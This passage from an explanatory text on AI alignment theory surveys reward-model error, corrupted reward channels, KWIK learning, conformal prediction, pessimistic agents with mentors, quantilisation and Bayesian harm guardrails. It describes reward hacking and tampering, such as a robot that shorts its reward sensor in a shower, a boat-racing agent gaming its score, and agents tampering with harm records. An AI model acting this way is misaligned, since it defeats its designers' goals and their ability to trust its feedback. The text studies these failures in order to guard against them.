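Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any data that depend on an action's outcomes only through their average value, as demonstrations do. Whatever values we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities change after training, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives those actions the chosen values. The proof requires that an action's reward can depend on its outcome, as it does for the beam.

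The theorem rules out a guarantee from demonstrations in one environment, but a real learner might still learn the sensible reward function rather than the swapped one. Designers would then be relying on the learner's biases instead of the data. In the beam example, more varied data would solve the problem. A noisily optimal demonstrator's choices show how much better lifting the beam is than leaving it, which is 2 with the old crane and 8.4 with the better one. Both numbers fit only if a successful lift is worth 10 more than leaving the beam and a drop is worth 6 less.

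Raters who compared a beam on the bridge with a beam in the river would settle the matter even sooner. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data always reduces the ambiguity if each resolves something the other doesn't. Within a single environment, however, most kinds of data seem to leave similar ambiguities, which is a reason to collect data from several environments. Even the best comparisons don't constrain the reward for events that can't happen in training, such as getting a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level.

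### Low error and high regret

A reward model learned from finite data will also contain errors. In work from 2024 and 2025, Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with low error on its training distribution can still yield a policy with high regret.

| Answer | Share of the training data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Strange | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

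Strange answers make up one in a thousand of the training data, and the learned reward is wrong by 1 on each of them, so its average error is 0.001. That would look excellent in any test on held-out data. A policy that always gives ordinary answers gets a true reward of 0.8. A policy that always gives strange answers gets a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 1, so training selects it. Its regret is 0.8, the highest possible here. If strange answers made up only one in a million of the training data, the average error would be a millionth and the regret would still be 0.8.

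The example needs the reward model to overrate something that is rare in the training data, a policy that can produce it often, and optimisation strong enough to find it. Low error does suffice when the policy can't move far from the data. Let ε be the average error, and suppose that neither the learned policy nor the best one gives any answer more than C times as often as the training data contain it. The reward model then misjudges the average reward of each policy by at most C × ε. In the worst case it underrates the best policy and overrates the learned one by that much, so

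regret ≤ 2 × C × ε

For the policy that gives only strange answers, C is 1,000 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 0.8. If C were 10, the bound would be 0.02.

The bound also shows that a small enough error always keeps regret low if the training data cover every answer. When the rarest answer makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, C can't exceed 1,000, and an average error below 0.00005 keeps regret below 0.1. But a language model can write so many different texts that nearly all of them have a tiny probability in any training set, and the error would then have to be far smaller than anyone could measure.

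With a KL penalty, the result depends on the penalty's strength. Suppose the policy initially gives ordinary and strange answers in the same proportions as the training data. Under a penalty of strength λ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(learned reward/λ).

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Share of strange answers after training | True reward |
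|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 0.02 | 96% | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

A strong penalty protects the policy in this example. But the change between 0.05 and 0.02 is abrupt, and the designers couldn't find it without knowing which answers the model overrates.

None of this shows that a typical reward model fails so badly. Gao and colleagues measured a gradual loss of quality. However, the theorem shows that low error on held-out data does not prove a reward model is safe to optimise. Lamparth and colleagues' 2026 proof about fixed sets of test outputs supports the same conclusion.

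### Corrupted reward channels

The learner may also receive false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In a real case, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by circling and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. The paper treats faulty sensors, badly chosen rewards, wireheading and misread human behaviour as one problem, in which a corruption function turns each state's true reward into the reward that the agent observes.

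If the corruption function can be anything, the agent can't learn the true rewards. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.7 for baking cakes. The following two worlds would both produce these observations.

| | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In world A, the sensor fails in the shower. In world B, the shower is as good as the sensor indicates, but the sensor exaggerates the value of cakes. A robot that stays in the shower has a regret of 0.7 per step in world A and none in world B, and the reverse is true for a robot that bakes. A robot that splits its time equally between showering and baking has a regret of 0.35 per step in both worlds, and no other policy has a lower worst-case regret.

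World B is world A with each true reward r replaced by 1 − r and the corruption adjusted so that the observations stay the same. Everitt and colleagues prove their "no free lunch" theorem by showing that any world has such a counterpart. Because the agent observes the same things in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both, so the more reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to the planner problem, where a learner that can't rule out any reward function for a person also can't guarantee less than half the maximum regret.

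Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They then limit the corruption by assuming that the designers know some states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even so, an agent that uses Bayes's rule to allow for corruption can have nearly the maximum regret. A reward received in the shower is evidence only about the shower, and collecting it again doesn't show whether the sensor works there.

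### Feedback about one state from another

The robot could instead get feedback about the shower while it is somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning. Suppose feedback received in the shower rates the shower at 1, while feedback received in the kitchen and in the hall rates it at 0. If at most one room corrupts feedback, the kitchen and the hall can't both be wrong, so the shower's true reward is 0 and the shower is the corrupt room.

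More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, feedback about a state received in 2q + 1 different states always has a correct majority. A single rating received in a state known to be safe is also enough. The construction behind the no-free-lunch theorem no longer works, because turning the shower from bad to good without changing the observations would require corruption in more rooms than the limit allows. Avoiding the theorem requires both feedback from other states and a limit on corruption, since without a limit every room could be corrupt.

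Everitt and colleagues use this to compare ways of learning values. A robot in an assistance game may misread what its supervisor does in one state as a wish to stay there, and so greatly overestimate the state's value. They consider two other methods safer because of how their feedback is arranged. One is learning values from stories, which can describe a shower to a robot that isn't near one. The other is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a supervisor evaluates only part of what the agent experiences.

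The majority argument assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. But some errors depend on what the feedback is about. If people everywhere believe that a bridge with a hidden crack is sound, they will say so wherever the agent is, even in a carefully secured laboratory.

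## What can be guaranteed: learners that ask, hold back or limit their optimisation

A learner that can't work out the intended goal from its data can still avoid acting on a wrong one. It can ask a person when the data leave the answer open, hold back from actions that might be disastrous, or limit how hard it searches for a high score. Theorists have proved guarantees for all three, but each rests on assumptions that the bridge builder might not meet.

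### Zero significant mistakes

Taylor and colleagues want guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." A system that is right 95 per cent of the time falls far short of this, making about 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of making 100 decisions without a mistake. That may be good enough for sorting photographs, but not for decisions where one mistake could be catastrophic. Taylor and colleagues also reject any solution that depends on the system not discovering some fact or strategy.

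A system can come closer to the standard by noticing when its training data don't determine how to classify a new case, and asking a person. Taylor and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. The system should ask only when it needs to, which is hard. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, so that the programmers have lost interest by the time it asks whether happy-looking things need brains.

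Trained networks are not naturally good at knowing when to ask. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, cite research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases. They propose a reinforcement learning method to improve this self-assessment. Better self-assessment would make a model's questions more useful but wouldn't guarantee that it asks before every serious mistake.

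### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning that forbids mistakes, usually called KWIK after the paper's title. At each step, the learner receives a case and either answers or says "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the right answer. A single wrong answer fails the whole run, and the learner may say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

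The simplest version starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. If they all agree on a new case, the learner gives their answer, which must be right because the true hypothesis is among them. If they disagree, it asks for the correct answer, which eliminates at least one false hypothesis. The learner therefore makes no mistakes and asks at most N − 1 questions.

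This run has four hypotheses about what the bridge builder's designers want. A dash marks a hypothesis that an earlier answer eliminated.

| Case, in order | A bridge stands | The camera shows a bridge | A bridge stands over a river | A steel bridge stands | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel bridge over a river, on camera | yes | yes | yes | yes | Answers "yes" |
| Stone bridge over a river, on camera | yes | yes | yes | no | Asks. The answer "yes" eliminates "steel" |
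| Stone bridge over a road, on camera | yes | yes | no | – | Asks. The answer "yes" eliminates "river" |
| Video of a bridge in front of the camera | no | yes | – | – | Asks. The answer "no" eliminates "camera" |
| Bridge out of the camera's view | yes | – | – | – | Answers "yes" |

The learner asks three questions, the most it could need. If the stone bridge over a road had come second, a single answer would have eliminated both "river" and "steel".

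The bound holds for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary chooses. This makes KWIK more suitable for agents than a test on held-out data, because an agent's actions affect which cases it encounters.

Some infinite sets of hypotheses also have a bound on the number of questions. If a reward is a weighted sum of d features and the answers contain no noise, Li and colleagues' learner needs at most d questions. For instance, Alice's robot could work out the reward for any path of dirt and grass from a few observed rewards, but it would ask about lava.

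Other sets require far more questions. Suppose an outcome is good only if it meets every condition on some unknown list drawn from n candidate conditions. A learner that may guess "bad" when unsure will make at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of questions that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 candidate conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the second may need about a million questions. Noise also increases the number of questions, because one answer no longer rules anything out for certain. If the answer to a single case is "yes" only with some fixed probability, Li and colleagues' method takes 185 questions to estimate that probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

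*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) analyses how a learner that is allowed a few mistakes can ask far fewer questions. Suppose there are 10,000 hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. It asks only when at least 100 hypotheses are on each side of a disagreement, which can happen at most 99 times. Otherwise it goes with the majority. If the majority turns out to be wrong, fewer than 100 hypotheses remain, and the learner can avoid further mistakes by asking whenever they disagree. It therefore asks fewer than 200 questions, compared with up to 9,999 for a learner that may never be wrong. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the one mistake could be.

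### A hypothesis that no answer eliminates

Now suppose the list contains two hypotheses, "a bridge stands" and the recorded-cases reading. The bound allows one question. The two hypotheses disagree about any new bridge, so the learner asks about it. But the answer "yes" also makes the bridge a recorded case, so it eliminates neither hypothesis. After 1,000 new bridges, the learner has asked 1,000 questions and both hypotheses remain.

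It hasn't made a mistake either, since it never answers when the two disagree. But there is no longer a limit on how many questions it will ask, so we can no longer expect it to ever work alone.

The proof fails because it requires each hypothesis to be a fixed function, which gives the same answer for the same situation whatever anyone has labelled in the meantime. We could meet this requirement by listing a separate hypothesis for every record the designers might end up with. With M possible situations, there are 2^M possible records. Any situation the learner hasn't yet asked about is labelled "yes" in half of the remaining records and "no" in the other half, so the learner has to ask about all M. It then only memorises answers and never generalises, and in a complex world it will hardly ever meet exactly the same situation twice.

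Designers who write the list of hypotheses by hand can leave out the recorded-cases reading. A learner that builds its own hypotheses from a world model may include it, and the designers would then need Demski's imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world without labellers.

"Whatever people would label as a bridge" causes the opposite problem. It is a fixed function, so the bound still holds. But when the learner asks about a convincing fake, a deceived person says "yes", which rules out the intended goal. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the learner will match the source of its answers.

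The true hypothesis may also be missing from the list. If we remove "a bridge stands" from the table above, the first three cases proceed as before and leave only "the camera shows a bridge". The learner then answers "yes" to the video without asking. It discovers that its list was inadequate only when an answer eliminates the last hypothesis, which may be too late. The same failure would occur if the learner's only input were the camera image.

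Li and colleagues left open the case where none of the learner's hypotheses is true. According to Taylor and colleagues, a later version by Szita and Szepesvári (2011) handles some such cases, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for weighted sums.

### Choosing the questions

A KWIK learner has to take cases as they come. In active learning, the learner chooses which cases to ask about, so it can need far fewer questions. If each question splits the remaining hypotheses in half, 10 questions are enough for 1,000 hypotheses, while a KWIK learner might need 999. In the tank story, an active learner would look through unlabelled photographs for a tank in bright sunshine and ask about it.

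The most informative question may be one that people can't sensibly answer. *Reliable prediction* notes that active learners tend to ask "weird" questions, and mentions limiting them to questions drawn from a realistic generative model. This limit, like ReQueST's realism setting, could rule out Demski's imaginary worlds.

The statistical guarantees usually require either a very simple set of hypotheses or test cases drawn independently from a source the learner could sample during training. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, the second condition fails because the opposing army learns that the tank detector is in use and starts to disguise its tanks. An agent can also break this condition without an opponent, by acting in new ways that lead to situations its training source never produced.

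A Bayesian classifier could also become unsure about the right cases without explicitly searching for questions to ask, provided it has a variable for what the data don't determine, such as how much brightness matters. Taylor and colleagues say that getting the right variables is difficult in practice.

### Sets of plausible answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a single one. Suppose the learner has 99 past cases with known labels, and a way to score how strange a label looks for a case. For a new case, it scores each possible label and keeps the label unless its score is among the five strangest when added to the 99 past scores. If the new case is like the old ones, the true label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the set contains the true label 95 per cent of the time.

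When both "bridge" and "no bridge" stay in the set, the designers know that the case is ambiguous and can have a person decide. The method requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is only slightly weaker than requiring independent draws from one source. The method doesn't need a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

The 95 per cent is also an average over all cases. If 4 per cent of cases are fake bridges, the method could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the guarantee. An agent that benefits from fakes would then produce more of them, and the cases would no longer be exchangeable. A higher confidence level makes errors rarer but also produces more ambiguous sets, and any level below 100 per cent still allows errors to continue indefinitely. The guarantee also does not distinguish the intended goal from "whatever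 people would label", because the "true label" here is the label that people gave.

### Acting on the worst plausible world

An agent that can ask about labels still needs a way to act when it is unsure how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that judges each policy by how it would do under the worst of the agent's plausible world models, and that can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. The worst-case planner in inverse reward design similarly judges plans by the worst plausible reward weights.

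The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability, then selects them from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β of the total. In the following example, the agent can use a familiar building method or a new one.

| World model | Posterior | Reward from the familiar method | Reward from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method works very well | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
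| The new method works fairly well | 26% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The new method ends in disaster | 4% | 0.6 | 0 |

With β at 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models. The new method is worth at least 0.7 in both, so the agent uses it. With β at 0.99, the agent keeps all three models and uses the familiar method. An agent that went by the average would choose the new method in either case, since its average value is about 0.81.

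A pessimistic agent explores little, so it needs the mentor to show it what is safe. At each step the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posteriors, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor acts instead of the agent if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's best worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

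They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened. For any such event E, consider a world model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. Until E happens, this copy predicts each observation as well as the true model does, so no observation can favour the true model over it. The recorded-cases reading had the same property, which ruined the KWIK bound, but this proof depends on it. As long as the copy is among the models the agent keeps, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or hands over to the mentor.

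The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world model and c is the prior of the gloomy copy as a fraction of w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β has to be 0.9999999 to keep this probability to 1 per cent. A preliminary period in which only the mentor acts would help. If it raised the probability of the true model to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would do.

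Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but they must include the true world model among the candidates and trust the mentor not to cause E. E must also be something that a computation within set limits could recognise from the agent's history. The agent is as cautious about good surprises as about bad ones, so the mentor may have to do useful new things first, such as building a suspension bridge when no one has ever built one.

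But the agent can do better than copy the mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

The performance results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and say that no general bound on regret is possible in environments with traps, where one mistake can be irreversible. The agent can also be computed only with very simple sets of world models.

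A pessimistic agent still pursues the reward signal. But interfering with that signal for the first time is an unprecedented event, so the theorem applies if the history shows when an action would interfere and the mentor never takes such an action. In that case, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not run the cable experiment that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later described.

### Quantilisation

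An agent can also limit the damage from a wrong goal by optimising for it less. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). Its example of the problem is an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

Her alternative, a quantiliser, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people have demonstrated. It ranks the actions by the stated reward, keeps the top fraction q and picks from these at random, keeping their relative probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was under that distribution, however badly the stated reward ranks the actions.

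Suppose q is 0.01, and one in a million of the trading plans people would come up with causes a crash. In the worst case, all of these crash-causing plans are in the top 1 per cent, and the quantiliser picks one of them with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A maximiser would certainly pick one if a crash gave the highest winnings. Lowering q to one in a million would remove the protection.

This also shows what designers give up for safety. A quantiliser can't reliably find a brilliant plan that people would think of once in a million attempts unless designers accept the same increase in the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster. Small risks also add up. Over 1,000 independent plans, the chance of at least one crash is about 0.1 per cent for the trusted distribution and up to 9.5 per cent for the quantiliser. If the quantiliser chooses separately at each step of a plan, the increases in risk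 multiply, so two steps at q = 0.01 could make a harmful pair of steps 10,000 times as likely.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound. It can return an output only if that output is among the n candidates, so the best of 16 is at most 16 times as likely as a single sample to be any particular output. With the 60,000 candidates in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the bound would be too loose to guarantee much.

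Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorems and examines where they apply. He divides the true reward into the stated reward U and an unstated part. Suppose the unstated part is never positive and costs k on average in the demonstrations. The quantiliser's expected true reward is then at least

(average U of the top fraction q) − k/q

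If the top 1 per cent average 10 and k is 0.02, the true reward is at least 10 − 2 = 8. Taylor also proved that quantilisers give the best guarantee available under these conditions.

The guarantee fails if the unstated part can be positive without limit. Suppose it is −100 for half the demonstrations and +100 for the other half, so the demonstrations look harmless on average. A quantiliser with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the half that scores −100. If nothing limits the unstated part in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

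Carey tested quantilisers on three games with a misleading stated reward. One rewarded a walker for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to hop a long way without falling. In all three games, quantilisers got more true reward than agents that maximised the stated reward. With q at 0.01, the quantiliser also clearly beat imitation at hopping, but in the other two games quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was a pinball game, the only one of the three that met the conditions of the theorem. The theorem describes a perfect quantiliser, while Carey's were networks trained on samples. The pinball recordings covered 380 games, so a q of 0.01 corresponds to about four games.

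How to train a good quantiliser is still an open problem, as a participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter says. Designers also need a trusted distribution that covers the task, and human demonstrations can't provide one for tasks that no person knows how to do.

For the bridge builder, quantilisation works even if nobody knows which goal the agent has learned. If human builders would fake the camera image in one plan in 100,000, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 and a sensor-level goal would fake it in at most one plan in 1,000.

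### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the agent and adds a guardrail that checks each action the agent proposes. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action causes harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on it.

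Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to taking advice from a committee where one member has the right theory. Averaging the members' predictions is dangerous if that member is in the minority. Following the most worried member is safe, but a single member with an implausible theory could then block everything. They compromise by following the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

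| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Posterior × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| B | 8% | 2% | 0.0016 |
| C | 2% | 60% | 0.012 |

A guardrail with a threshold of 10 per cent allows the action if it uses the average, 2.3 per cent. If the data are independent draws from one source, Bengio and colleagues instead use the theory with the highest product in the last column. That theory is C, so the guardrail refuses the action. They prove that with enough data, the true chance of harm is no higher than the chance under the chosen theory, but their proof doesn't give the amount needed.

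Another bound does not assume that the data are independent draws, since an agent's data are not. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept. B holds 8 of the first 98 percentage points, or about 0.08, and C holds 2 of 100, or 0.02. If α is 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and allows the action, but if α is 0.0005, it also keeps C and refuses.

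If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never drops the true theory and its bound holds at every step. For example, if the prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0005.

The researchers tested this on a game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions and too high a reward caused an explosion, so profit conflicted with safety. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom caused an explosion but earned little. With α near one, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the simple average. Even a guardrail that used the true theory let many games end in an explosion when the threshold was 10 per cent, because the risk accumulates. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk lead to an explosion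 93 per cent of the time.

Bengio and colleagues also consider a pair of theories that closely matches the bridge builder's problem. One is about when harm occurs, and the other is about when the system records harm. While the recording works, the two theories predict the same data, so their relative probability stays the same. If the recording fails, the evidence starts to favour the theory about records, just as wrong labels favour the recorded-cases reading.

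With α small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the recording first fails. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can refuse the first act of tampering and so prevent the agent from making the record unreliable. This works only if the guardrail foresees the tampering, and it doesn't help if the record was wrong from the start.

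Much of this has not been built yet. Exact posteriors require too much computation, the bound may forbid many harmless actions, and somebody has to supply data about harm. If a network estimates the bound, the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors, just as a policy exploits errors in a reward model.

### The guarantees side by side

The table omits minimax regret training, described alongside CoinRun, because it guarantees performance on a reward that is already correct. The methods in the table are meant for learners that may have the wrong goal or the wrong world model.

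| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | Price | Recorded-cases and sensor-level readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK learning | No wrong answers | One fixed hypothesis on the list is true, and people answer correctly | Up to N − 1 questions, or far more for complex goals | Never eliminates the recorded-cases reading. Eliminates the sensor-level one if someone can identify a fake |
| Active learning | A low error rate from few labels | Simple hypotheses, or test cases from the training source | Questions that people may find hard to answer | Only if the learner can ask about a case that separates the goals |
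| Conformal prediction | The set contains the true label 95 per cent of the time | Exchangeable cases | Several answers for unclear cases, and errors in 5 per cent | No, because it concerns the labels people give |
| Pessimism with a mentor | The agent probably never causes a given event for the first time, and eventually matches the mentor | The true world model is a candidate, and the mentor is safe | The mentor's time, few novelties and impractical computation | Corrects neither, but can prevent the first act of tampering |
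| Quantilisation | Expected harm at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution | The trusted distribution is rarely harmful, and the unstated reward has limited upside | Gives up plans that people would almost never produce | Corrects neither, but limits the harm from both |
| Posterior bound on harm | The true chance of harm stays below the bound with probability 1 − δ | The true theory has a large enough prior | Refuses many harmless actions | Keeps theories of real and recorded harm until the recording first fails |
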